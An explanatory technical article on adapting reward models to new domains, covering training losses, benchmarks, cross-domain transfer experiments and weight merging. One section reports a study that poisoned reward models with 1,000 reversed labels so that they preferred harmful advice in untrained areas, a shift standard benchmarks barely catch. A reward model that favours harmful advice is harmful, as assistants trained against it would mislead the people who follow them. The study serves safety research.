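# Adapting language-model reward models to new domains

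## Reward models, domains and what adaptation has to change

A reward model is a language model that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on people's comparisons of responses, then use its scores in place of human judgments because no team of annotators can read everything a language model writes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, an optimizer adjusts the assistant's weights so that its responses receive higher scores from the reward model.

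The comparisons used to train a reward model come from some domain, a body of prompts and responses with its own subject matter, style and standards of quality. A reward model that works well on everyday chat may rank answers badly in law or university mathematics, where experts who could supply comparisons are few and expensive. Adaptation is the attempt to make a reward model trained in one domain (the source) work in another (the target) with few or no comparisons from the target.

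### How a language model becomes a reward model

A language model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to turn a language model into a reward model, which is to replace that layer with a linear layer that has a single output. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Everything below the new layer comes from the language model, including whatever that model had learned about the world. The comparisons used to train the reward model add few facts, since each label records only which of two responses won, which is at most one bit of information.

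The training data are preference pairs, each a prompt with a preferred response y⁺ and another response y⁻. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a probability that the preferred response wins, and the Bradley-Terry loss is minus the log of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

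For example, a prompt might ask for 15% of 80. One response gives 12, the other gives 15, and the annotator prefers 12. Early in training, the correct response might score 0.7 and the wrong one 1.2. The difference is −0.5, σ(−0.5) is 0.378, and the loss is 0.974. The gradient pushes the correct response's score up and the wrong one's down, each with strength 1 − 0.378 = 0.622. After some steps the scores may be reversed, which gives a probability of 0.622 and a loss of 0.474. Once the correct response leads by 3, the loss is 0.049 and the gradient's strength is 0.047, so the pair has almost no further effect on the weights.

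The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the loss, so training does not ensure that a score of 4 means the same thing across prompts, let alone across domains. Any method that compares raw scores across models has to account for this.

This simple loss has held up. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used it alone to train eight reward models on 26 million curated pairs, and report that their 8-billion-parameter model beat all existing open reward models on seven benchmarks. They also compared several models built on one 27-billion-parameter base and found that every variant with a modified loss did worse on average than the original, though they caution that this covers a single model series. If the pairs matter more than the loss, domains with very few pairs are at a disadvantage.

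### Scores, written judgments and their uses

The model just described is a scalar reward model. A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and writes its verdict as text. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the common set-up, in which the model takes in both responses, writes a critique or rationale, and then names the winner. Some generative reward models are trained specifically as judges, while others are general-purpose models prompted to judge, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge.

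Prompted reward models are attractive for a new domain because their standards can be written as text that an expert can edit. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a judge in *Open Rubric System*. An unmodified language model compares two responses against criteria that it generates from written principles. Domain experts study the judge's failures and revise the principles, without retraining the model.

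Written judgments take more computation and can depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the responses. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) found that swapping this order flipped 21.9% of a prompted 8-billion-parameter model's decisions, compared with 0.2% for a scalar model that scores each response alone. The prompted model was small and answered without reasoning first, so better judges may flip less often.

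In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization needs a number for every response, and a scalar model supplies it directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model in its basic form. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the assistant itself, with this quantity in place of the score:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

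Here π is the probability that the assistant assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant. Training pushes the ratio π/π_ref higher for the preferred response than for the other one. When the pairs have no labels yet, a reward model supplies them. In the online version described in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025), the assistant generates new responses to each prompt and a reward model labels them as preferred or not. Best-of-N doesn't change any weights. The developer samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

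The effect of a reward model's error depends on how the model is used. When labelling pairs, only the sign of the score difference matters, and in best-of-N, only which response scores highest. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores, and the assistant can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in their training runs for *RewardBench 2* that results can degrade badly when the reward model and the assistant descend from different base models, so a developer cannot choose a reward model on accuracy alone.

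### What goes wrong in a new domain

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* that two datasets can both be presented as measuring helpfulness and still differ in their prompts, response styles, annotation protocols and preferences. Sorting a reward model's failures by what the model lacks helps in choosing an adaptation method.

Sometimes the new domain's text is unfamiliar to the reward model. A model trained on chat might receive a hospital note that reads "pt c/o SOB x3d, r/o PE" (the patient has complained of shortness of breath for three days; rule out a pulmonary embolism). The underlying language model may encode the medical facts, and doctors and chat users might even rank the responses alike, but the internal features that tracked quality in ordinary prose respond poorly to shorthand. Le and colleagues found evidence of a similar problem even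 between ordinary datasets. A reward model they trained on HelpSteer3, a set of helpfulness comparisons, lost much of its accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then added a penalty that kept the network's internal representations close to those of the original language model. This method used no examples from the target domain, and it came out best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with other training methods, on measures that covered both source and target. The models in these experiments were trained on labels from a smaller model, so the size of the effect may differ with human labels.

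In other cases the text is ordinary, but the reward model lacks the knowledge to judge it. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) started with a reward model that picked the better of two mathematical answers 68.2% of the time. Merging its weights with those of a language model fine-tuned on mathematics raised accuracy to 85.2% without any added comparisons. Correct solutions were still supposed to beat wrong ones, so the most likely explanation is that the original model lacked mathematical knowledge. However, the test compares human solutions with wrong machine-written ones, so part of the gain could come from better recognition of style.

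Some domains have different standards for a good reply. When a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit, chat annotators prefer a short, confident reply, but a solicitor marks down any reply that fails to ask which jurisdiction applies. The wording is familiar to the reward model and the law may be too, but the label is reversed. If training on chat led the model to score the confident reply 3 points higher, the loss on that pair is 0.049 under the chat label and 3.049 under the solicitor's. More legal knowledge does not fix this. People who hold the new standard have to supply it, as comparisons or as written rules. Training on both sets of labels at once can also pull the weights in opposite directions, which is one cause of negative transfer, where training on one domain reduces accuracy in another.

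A real domain usually brings a mixture, and a low accuracy figure does not show which part is to blame.

### What a developer may have to work with

The choice of method depends as much on the available material as on the fault.

| Available in the target domain | Methods it allows | What they can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Choosing among existing reward models; prompting a general model with written standards | Any fault that one of the existing models lacks; standards, so far as someone can write them down |
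| Unlabelled text | Training the network to represent target text much as it represents source text | Unfamiliar text |
| A fine-tuned specialist model | Merging its weights into the reward model | Missing knowledge |
| A handful of labelled pairs | Reweighting an ensemble, meaning several small output layers on one shared network | Different standards, if some of the layers already reflect them |
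| A few thousand labelled pairs | Fine-tuning the reward model; training a separate expert for the domain | All of these in part, within the limits of what the base model knows |

Specialist models are easier to find than expert comparisons. Lin and colleagues note that public repositories already hold many good ones, but their method needs a specialist with the same architecture and pre-trained starting point as the reward model. It also needs a small labelled set to decide how much of the specialist to mix in, so "no new comparisons" is not strictly accurate. Unlabelled text is more limited because it doesn't indicate which of two responses an expert would choose. A field may struggle to collect even the few thousand pairs at the bottom of the table, which are less than a thousandth of the number Liu and colleagues used.

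### Pairwise accuracy and the two RewardBenches

Researchers mostly report pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gets 50%, so a model at 68% is little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect accuracy.

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, applies this measure to 2,985 pairs in four sections. Chat (358 pairs) contains fairly easy comparisons, and Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and near misses. Safety (740) tests whether a model prefers refusals when a request is dangerous and answers when it only sounds dangerous. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code and mathematics with faulty versions. The original score also included a fifth section of older test sets at half weight. Some papers, such as Lin and colleagues', omit that section, which affects comparisons between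 papers. ArmoRM, the leader in 2024, scored 89.0 with the older sets and averaged 90.8 on the other four sections.

RewardBench 2 is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, which Malik and colleagues wrote or collected. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In most domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one above all three, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following (for instance, answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. The ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and gives the correct answers similar scores. The final score is the unweighted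 average of the six domain scores.

The change of format alone has a large effect on accuracy. Nandakishore scored the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 on RewardBench 2, leaving out ties, and got 87.6% with four responses per item but 95.0% after splitting the same items into pairs. A model that won each comparison independently 95.0% of the time would win all three 85.7% of the time, so most of the drop comes from requiring three wins instead of one.

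On the original RewardBench the same model reached 97.6% in Nandakishore's measurement of October 2026, which leaves almost no room at the top. On RewardBench 2 its official score of 84.1 is the highest in Malik and colleagues' table of top models, and prompted judges have since edged past it. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, report 85.1 for a general model that works from criteria written for each prompt, with small programs to check explicit constraints. Chen and colleagues report 85.0 for theirs, or 86.0 when the judge also receives evidence specific to each item. A lead of a point or two on a test of this size is close to a tie. The domain scores are more informative:

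| RewardBench 2 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Weng and colleagues' judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 79.5 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 71.0 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 88.1 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 92.2 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 82.7 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 97.3 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 85.1 | 79.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that newer ones have overtaken, scores almost five points below Skywork's specialised scalar model overall but twelve points above it in mathematics, where knowledge matters. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) attributes Skywork's lead in safety to a dedicated set of safety comparisons in the model's training data. The paper's own rubric-based judge scores only 72.4 in safety but beats Skywork by 81.9 to 64.1 on precise instructions.

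High scores on the original RewardBench are somewhat suspect. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork's developers had to remove 4,957 pairs from an earlier training set because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Liu and colleagues found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on seven newer benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of 2024, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the assistant after training. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores track best-of-N results more closely. Neither benchmark has a section for law or medicine, so even a near-perfect score is weak evidence about how a reward model would rank two legal opinions.

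## What training on one domain does to another

A developer who has comparisons from two domains can train one reward model on both or a separate model for each. A single model takes fewer computing resources to run. It may also be better, because training on comparisons of how clearly a tax form is explained can help the model judge explanations of a diagnosis, an effect called positive transfer. Separate models are worth the extra resources when negative transfer is large, meaning that training on one domain makes the model much worse on the other.

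Measuring either effect requires a baseline. Suppose a model trained on chat ranks 60% of legal pairs correctly and a model trained on law ranks 75%. The chat data were less useful than the legal data, but they did harm only if the first model would have scored above 60% without them. The experiments below use different baselines, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

### Three domains, seven training sets

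Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, tested whether pooling domains does harm. The data came from a preference set of 21,680 items, more than 98% of them in Chinese. Two annotators ranked the responses and resolved disagreements by discussion. Quan trained a version of a 1.8-billion-parameter model on every combination of three categories, roleplay (4,150 items), chitchat (3,315) and text creation (6,498), and tested each version on all three.

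| Trained on | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| Chitchat | 52.4 | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Text creation | 50.8 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| Roleplay and chitchat | 54.2 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| Roleplay and text creation | 53.3 | 50.9 | 55.6 |
| Chitchat and text creation | 51.7 | 52.5 | 56.4 |
| All three | 52.0 | 51.5 | 54.8 |

For each category, the model trained on that category alone scores highest. Training on all three lowers the score by 4.7 points in roleplay, 2.8 in chitchat and 3.3 in text creation. Chance is 50, so even these small drops can be a large share of what a model has learned. In roleplay, the single-category model is 6.7 points above chance and the joint model is 2.0 above, so by this measure training on all three lost about 70% of what the model had learned about roleplay.

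It is hard to know how seriously to take these results, because Quan gives neither the number of test pairs nor error bars. With 500 test pairs, an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 3 points if their errors are independent. All three gaps could then be due to chance. With 2,000 pairs, the roleplay gap would be unlikely to be due to chance, but the chitchat gap would still be doubtful. Two models tested on the same pairs tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but variation between training runs adds to it. The paper's main results give 57.6% for a single model on roleplay, apparently in the same set-up that gave 56.7% here.

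The pattern across the table looks more convincing than any single gap. Adding another category lowers accuracy in all nine comparisons with the single-category models, and for each category, the model trained on all three is the least accurate of the four trained on that category. However, the nine comparisons use only three single-category models, and one poor run of the three-category model would lower a whole row of results.

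Another result in the paper gives a stronger reason for doubt. Quan also trained a single model on the entire dataset, which adds two kinds of question answering and a small miscellaneous group. It scored 58.2% overall. Separate models for each category average 58.3%, assuming the test pairs are split among the categories in the same proportions as the dataset. If pooling lowered scores by three to five points per category, the pooled model should have scored about 55%. The results are also close for 7-billion-parameter models, at 59.2% pooled and 59.4% separate, and for 14-billion-parameter models, at 60.5% for both. Perhaps the question-answering pairs helped enough to offset the damage, or perhaps the joint runs in the small experiment went badly for some other reason. Quan used the cross-training results to justify giving each domain its own expert. That design may have merit, but these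 results are weak evidence for it.

### Ten thousand pairs, half of them about counselling

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, got a different result from a domain that seems far from general chat. They collected 26,483 messages like those a client might bring to a counsellor. For each message, four language models drawn from a pool of twenty answered as therapists. GPT-4o marked every answer from 1 to 5 on seven principles written with experts in social work and psychiatry, such as showing empathy, prompting the client to reflect and supporting the client's own decisions. Two answers became a preference pair if their average marks differed by at least one point. Two professional therapists judged 200 of the pairs and agreed with each other on 174. One agreed with the dataset's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170.

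The experiment compared three 8-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on 10,000 pairs. The first was trained only on counselling pairs, the second only on pairs from HelpSteer2, a general-purpose dataset, and the third on 5,000 of each. All three were tested on 2,324 held-out counselling pairs and the original RewardBench.

| | 10,000 counselling | 5,000 of each | 10,000 general |
|---|---|---|---|
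| Counselling: accuracy | 96.3% | 95.8% | 85.5% |
| Counselling: calibration error | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| Counselling: AUROC | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.935 |
| Counselling: Brier score | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.099 |
| RewardBench: accuracy | 74.5% | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| RewardBench: calibration error | 0.127 | 0.037 | 0.038 |
| RewardBench: AUROC | 0.849 | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| RewardBench: Brier score | 0.177 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
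| Average accuracy | 85.4% | 92.7% | 87.1% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score is the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities. Lower is better for both. AUROC measures how well those probabilities separate the two possible outcomes, and a perfect score is 1.

The mixture has the best average by more than five points, but averaging two tests favours any model that has seen both kinds of data, so the mixture could win even with no transfer between its halves. The comparisons within each test are better evidence of transfer. Removing half the counselling pairs lowered the counselling test score by 0.5 points, or about 12 pairs. Replacing half the general pairs with counselling ones raised RewardBench accuracy by 0.8 points, or about 24 pairs if all 2,985 count equally. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable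 from zero.

Zhang and colleagues also added the whole counselling set to HelpSteer2 without holding the total fixed. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.6 to 86.1 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 86.6 to 87.2 for an 8-billion one. The second gain looks unreliable, because the 8-billion model trained on 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs in the fixed-budget experiment scored 88.8, 2.2 points more than the HelpSteer2-only model here. The experiments are good evidence that counselling data did no visible damage to general judgment when general data were also present, but weaker evidence that counselling data improved it.

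The authors think that adding counselling pairs improved the model's results in RewardBench's safety and chat sections, and they offer two reasons. First, they say the pairs train a model to notice risks to a vulnerable person. When the prompt asked how to perform an appendectomy on a spouse at home, the general model often scored a compliant answer higher, whereas the model with counselling data favoured a sympathetic but firm refusal. Second, they argue that the pairs teach a preference for sincere, emotionally detailed writing over filler, and they give the example of a request to expand the sentence "It changed my life." Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on individual examples. Adding the same number of GPT-4o-labelled pairs on a neutral subject would show whether the counselling content contributed to the improvement.

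The choice of general data also matters. The model trained on HelpSteer2 pairs scored 85.5% on counselling without training on any counselling data. An older Skywork reward model, also built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and highly ranked on RewardBench, scored 57.9%.

### Training on one dataset and testing on its neighbours

Le and colleagues examined this kind of gap between datasets that share a label. They used three datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each model on only one dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and from the other two in its group.

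Their main subject was weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from the labels of a smaller one. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The procedure has three steps. A small model, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, learns from the real labels on half of the source data. It then labels the other half, giving for each pair a probability q that response A beats response B. An 8-billion-parameter student learns to match those probabilities by minimising

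$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

where p is the student's own Bradley-Terry probability. The authors did this for all six datasets with Llama and Qwen models and averaged over three random seeds, which makes 12 tests on the source dataset and 24 on other datasets.

Gains on a student's own training dataset mostly carried over to other datasets, where a gain means that the student beat its teacher on the same test. With the plain loss above, the student beat its teacher in 9 of the 12 tests on its own dataset and 22 of the 24 tests on others. The average gain was 1.2 points on its own dataset and 2.4 on others, probably because the small teachers were weak outside their own dataset and so easier to beat. But a student's gain on its own dataset was a poor guide to its gains elsewhere. The Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons gained 3.1 points on that dataset and nothing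 on RAIL, a set labelled by several criteria for responsible AI. The Qwen student trained on RAIL lost half a point on RAIL and gained more than 1.5 on each of the other two datasets.

Beating a weak teacher is a low bar. In the away tests the students scored 6.4 points below models of the same size that had trained on the target dataset's real labels. Training the large model on real source labels recovered only 1.2 of those points. The other 5.2 came from the change of dataset. The results of the Llama models trained on real labels form a cross-training table like Quan's, with scores much further from chance:

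| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 11.7 points lower on Anthropic's test than one trained on Anthropic's own data, but only 3.8 points lower on UltraFeedback's test than one trained on UltraFeedback. With Qwen, the large model trained on HelpSteer3's real labels scored higher than the small teacher on HelpSteer3 (79.2 vs. 75.7) but slightly lower on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs (58.4 vs. 59.4).

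For harmlessness, training on another dataset surprisingly sometimes worked better than training on the target's own. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares safer with less safe answers, the Llama model scored 89.3% when trained on that set's own labels, 92.6% when trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and 96.5% when trained on RAIL, although RAIL has 7,862 training pairs and PKU-SafeRLHF has 26,874. The order was the same for Qwen. One possible reason is that the other datasets have cleaner labels. Averaged over both model families, training on real labels from another dataset instead of the target's own lowered scores by 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness.

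None of these models was trained on source and target data together, so the penalties show how far one dataset falls short as a substitute for another. A developer who already has Anthropic's comparisons cannot tell from these penalties whether adding HelpSteer3's would hurt performance.

### A thousand reversed labels

The datasets in the experiments so far were all meant to encourage good answers. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) deliberately trained reward models on bad answers to see whether emergent misalignment occurs in them too. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, when they found that a language model fine-tuned on insecure code began to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

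Puri and Prakash started with two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro to write questions in the voice of ordinary people, along with plausible but dangerous answers, and separately to write sound answers to the same questions. In one medical pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound answer is to have the child seen that day, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. They tuned each reward model for a single pass through 1,000 pairs, either all medical or all financial, with the harmful answer always labelled as preferred. They trained the output layer and a LoRA adapter, a small set of low-rank weight changes added to a frozen model.

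The test consisted of 799 new pairs in eight areas of advice: careers, finance, home safety, law, medicine, relationships, sport and computer security. A different language model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote them so that a reward model could not succeed by recognising DeepSeek's style. Before tuning, neither reward model scored the harmful answer higher in any pair. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the harmful answer higher. The figures after tuning cover only the seven areas not used in training.

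| | Llama, medical pairs | Llama, financial pairs | Qwen, medical pairs | Qwen, financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, before tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model, after tuning | 86.0% | 97.3% | 90.3% | 95.1% |
| Language model, before tuning (all eight areas) | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Language model, supervised fine-tuning | 53.9% | 57.5% | 46.7% | 49.1% |
| Language model, DPO | 66.6% | 72.2% | 31.0% | 31.9% |

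The reward-model rates here are averages of the paper's figures for each area. Its summary tables list 94.9% for the Llama model tuned on finance and 91.4% for the Qwen model tuned on medicine, which differ from these averages by too little to matter. The rates varied by area. After medical tuning, the Llama reward model chose the harmful answer in every home-safety pair but in only 55% of the pairs about relationships.

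The lower rows show the language models from which Skywork's developers built the reward models. Puri and Prakash tuned them on the same 1,000 pairs, either by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the harmful answers, or by DPO, which uses both answers. They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable. The direction of the difference is clear, but they measured the two kinds of model differently. A reward model's score is its actual output. For the language models, they compared the average log-probability per token of the two texts, and a model can score a harmful text higher on this measure without ever writing one. In a separate test with eight open-ended questions, supervised fine-tuning led to harmful answers in 1.2% to 8% of cases, and DPO led to none in 800 cases.

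A control run helps explain how so few pairs could overturn training on 26 million. Each reward model was tuned on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled as preferred. The Llama model still scored the sound answer higher in 90.5% of the test pairs, but the sound answer's average lead shrank from 37.1 to 3.0. After the harmful tuning, the harmful answer led by 2.6 or 3.6. So most of the drop also occurs with harmless data, and the harmful labels add the last few points that put the harmful answer ahead.

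The network's internal states show the same pattern. The score depends on the angle between the internal state at the last token and the output layer's weights. In the original Llama model, the internal states for sound and harmful answers lay 27.6° apart. Both the polite and the harmful tuning reduced this to about 4°. Only the harmful tuning then moved the states for harmful answers closer to the output layer's direction than those for sound answers, by little more than one degree. Ten steps into a 63-step run, the narrowing was well under way, but the Llama models still scored the sound answer higher in more than 90% of pairs. The authors do not claim that the narrowing is necessary for the reversal, and DPO changed the language models' preferences without it.

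A developer checking the tuned models on a standard benchmark could easily miss the damage. The Llama models lost 4.8 and 5.3 points overall on RewardBench 2, and their safety scores were still 89.8 and 85.3. Part of the reason is that the new preference is narrower than a general preference for harm. On pairs written for the eight open-ended questions, the tuned Llama models chose the harmful answer in 17% and 37% of cases, and the Qwen models in 24% and 51%. The rates were high for a question about a troublesome husband and close to zero for one about which historical figures to invite to dinner. The harm takes the same form in all eight areas of advice, a calm and plausible recommendation that would hurt the person who followed it.

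Nearly every configuration was run only once, both reward models come from the same developer, and language models wrote all the pairs. Puri and Prakash did not train an assistant against a reversed reward model, so the harm to a finished product is still an inference.

### Separating the causes

When a reward model's accuracy on one domain drops after training on another, the cause may be a smaller share of useful data, a network too small for both domains, quirks of the datasets, or conflicting standards between the domains. These causes call for different remedies, and each experiment rules out some of the causes.

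Less data per domain is the easiest explanation to dismiss. Quan's joint training sets include all the data from the separate ones, so no category lost any pairs. Zhang and colleagues halved each domain's share, and accuracy barely changed. The smallest of Le and colleagues' datasets transferred remarkably well to PKU-SafeRLHF, which would be surprising if quantity were the main factor. Puri and Prakash used the same number of pairs, 1,000, in the harmful and polite runs.

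Limited capacity could explain the results of Quan's three-category experiment, which used a small model. But a model of the same size handled the whole dataset about as well as separate models did, and using larger models did not consistently change that comparison. Zhang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model improved on both tests when they added counselling data. Le and colleagues train each model on a single dataset, so two domains never compete for the same weights. Limited capacity also doesn't explain why a reward model would reverse its ranking of advice while keeping most of its accuracy on RewardBench 2.

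Dataset artefacts are much harder to exclude. Quan's three categories went through one annotation process, which rules out differences between annotation teams. Zhang and colleagues cannot rule out artefacts in the counselling score, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test pairs and the test kept only the best and worst of four answers. A reward model could do well there partly by recognising which language models tend to write the losing answers. RewardBench comes from other sources, so that shortcut would not explain a gain on it. The datasets of Le and colleagues differ in almost every respect. The preferred answer averages 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. HelpSteer3 uses graded human preferences, Anthropic's data uses a simple human choice, and UltraFeedback uses ratings by GPT-4. Le and colleagues say they cannot separate these factors. Puri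 and Prakash had the tightest controls. They used answers of similar length and hedging and a different writer for the test, though they built the prompts for both sets in the same way. Their polite control was looser, as its preferred answers were 29% longer and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark.

If two domains reward opposite things, a model trained on one should score below 50% in the other. Quan's six results for models tested on an unfamiliar category range from 49.8% to 52.4%, which suggests a lack of transfer more than a conflict. But these models had learned so little about their own categories that even completely opposite standards could not have lowered their scores far below 50%. The large models that Le and colleagues trained on real labels never scored below 58% on another dataset. Zhang and colleagues' general model scored 85.5% on counselling, so the general and counselling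 standards must favour the same answer in most of those pairs. An average can still hide a minority of pairs where the standards conflict, such as the tenant's question about a deposit.

Only Puri and Prakash reversed a model's rankings in areas the tuning never touched, where it ranked just 3% to 14% of pairs correctly. They did this by reversing every label in the tuning data. The polite control shows that narrow tuning alone does not cause the effect. Experts in a new field would disagree with the old standard on some pairs and agree with it on others. An experiment on that case would keep the prompts and answers fixed, have annotators from both fields label them, and vary the share of pairs on which the two groups disagree.

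## DogeRM: merging a specialist language model into a reward model

DogeRM, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024, adapts a reward model by averaging its weights with those of a language model already fine-tuned on a domain such as mathematics. The reward model has been trained on general preferences, and DogeRM does not train it further, whereas the cross-training experiments trained every reward model on more comparisons. The specialist language model has learned to write solutions but has not been trained on preference pairs. The hope is that some of what it learned will help the reward model judge solutions.

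Researchers call this kind of combination "model merging." It needs no gradient steps, and the merged model is no larger or slower than the original.

### The merge, step by step

Both models must have the same architecture and descend from the same pre-trained model. Lin and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They fine-tuned one copy on 10,000 instructions with answers, then trained it as a reward model on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts. For mathematics, they used two public specialists built on LLaMA-2 7B, MetaMath and MAmmoTH. They found no code specialist with a well-documented training history, so they trained their own on about 185,000 synthetic programming examples.

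Each model consists of an embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, a stack of transformer layers and an output layer. The merge treats them differently:

1. In the transformer layers, each merged weight is an average of the two models' weights, with a share λ for the specialist:

$$\theta^{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta^{\text{specialist}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta^{\text{reward}}$$

2. Embeddings of tokens that both models share get the same average. If only one model has a token, such as a padding marker added during fine-tuning, the merged model takes that model's embedding unchanged.
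3. The merged model keeps the reward model's scalar head, the output layer that produces the score. The specialist's output layer plays no part.

A toy model shows how merging could correct a ranking. Suppose the score is a single hidden feature that depends on how polished a response sounds and whether its arithmetic is correct. The main results use λ = 0.35, so the merged weight on polish is 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 1.0 = 0.72.

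| Toy model | Weight on polish | Weight on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Reward model | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Merged, λ = 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

A wrong answer has a polish of 1, and a correct one has a polish of 0.5. The original reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.5, so it ranks the wrong answer higher. The merged model scores the wrong answer 0.72 and the correct one 0.36 + 0.70 = 1.06.

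The toy example assumes that the specialist encodes correctness in the feature that the head uses, but nothing in the specialist's training required this. If the specialist had used a feature that the head ignores, the merge would have weakened the preference for polish and changed nothing else.

### Why averaging can work at all

It helps to look at what fine-tuning changed rather than at the weights themselves. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained ones, τ = θ^fine-tuned − θ^pre-trained. If both models share a starting point θ, the average becomes

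$$\theta^{\text{merged}} = \theta + \lambda\,\tau^{\text{specialist}} + (1-\lambda)\,\tau^{\text{reward}}$$

The merged model is therefore the whole pre-trained model plus 35% of the specialist's changes and 65% of the reward model's. In the toy model, the two sets of changes affect different weights, so they don't interfere with each other. Similarly, Ilharco and colleagues found that image classifiers' task vectors for different tasks were close to orthogonal. When they added the vectors for two tasks, the combined model kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. With eight tasks, the best combined model kept 91.2%.

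They also tried to improve a model on one task by using other people's specialist models, which is close to DogeRM's purpose. They searched 427 public checkpoints for the one that most helped a fine-tuned text classifier, using held-out labelled data to choose the checkpoint and its scaling. The average score over four tasks rose from 78.1 to 78.6. These classifiers had already trained on their target tasks, so they had less to gain than a reward model in an unfamiliar domain. The paper left merging models with newly added output layers to future work. DogeRM does this by merging only the layers that both models have.

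The shared starting point is essential. Two networks trained from scratch can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging the fifth unit of one with the fifth unit of the other then produces nonsense. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, explain that shared pre-training prevents this by limiting how far the models drift apart. For two reward models φ₁ and φ₂ fine-tuned from a shared start, they observed that accuracy along the straight line between them is at least as good as the average of the two ends:

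$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2\big)\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\phi_1)+\lambda\,\text{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

*Rewarded Soups* (Ramé and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported the same kind of connection between models fine-tuned on different rewards. Even if the inequality held for DogeRM, it would guarantee little, because one end of the line would be a mathematics model attached to a head it never trained with, which might do no better than chance. With accuracies of 68.2% for the reward model and 50% for the mathematics model, the inequality guarantees only 61.8% at λ = 0.35. That is worse than not merging, so only an experiment can show whether a merge helps.

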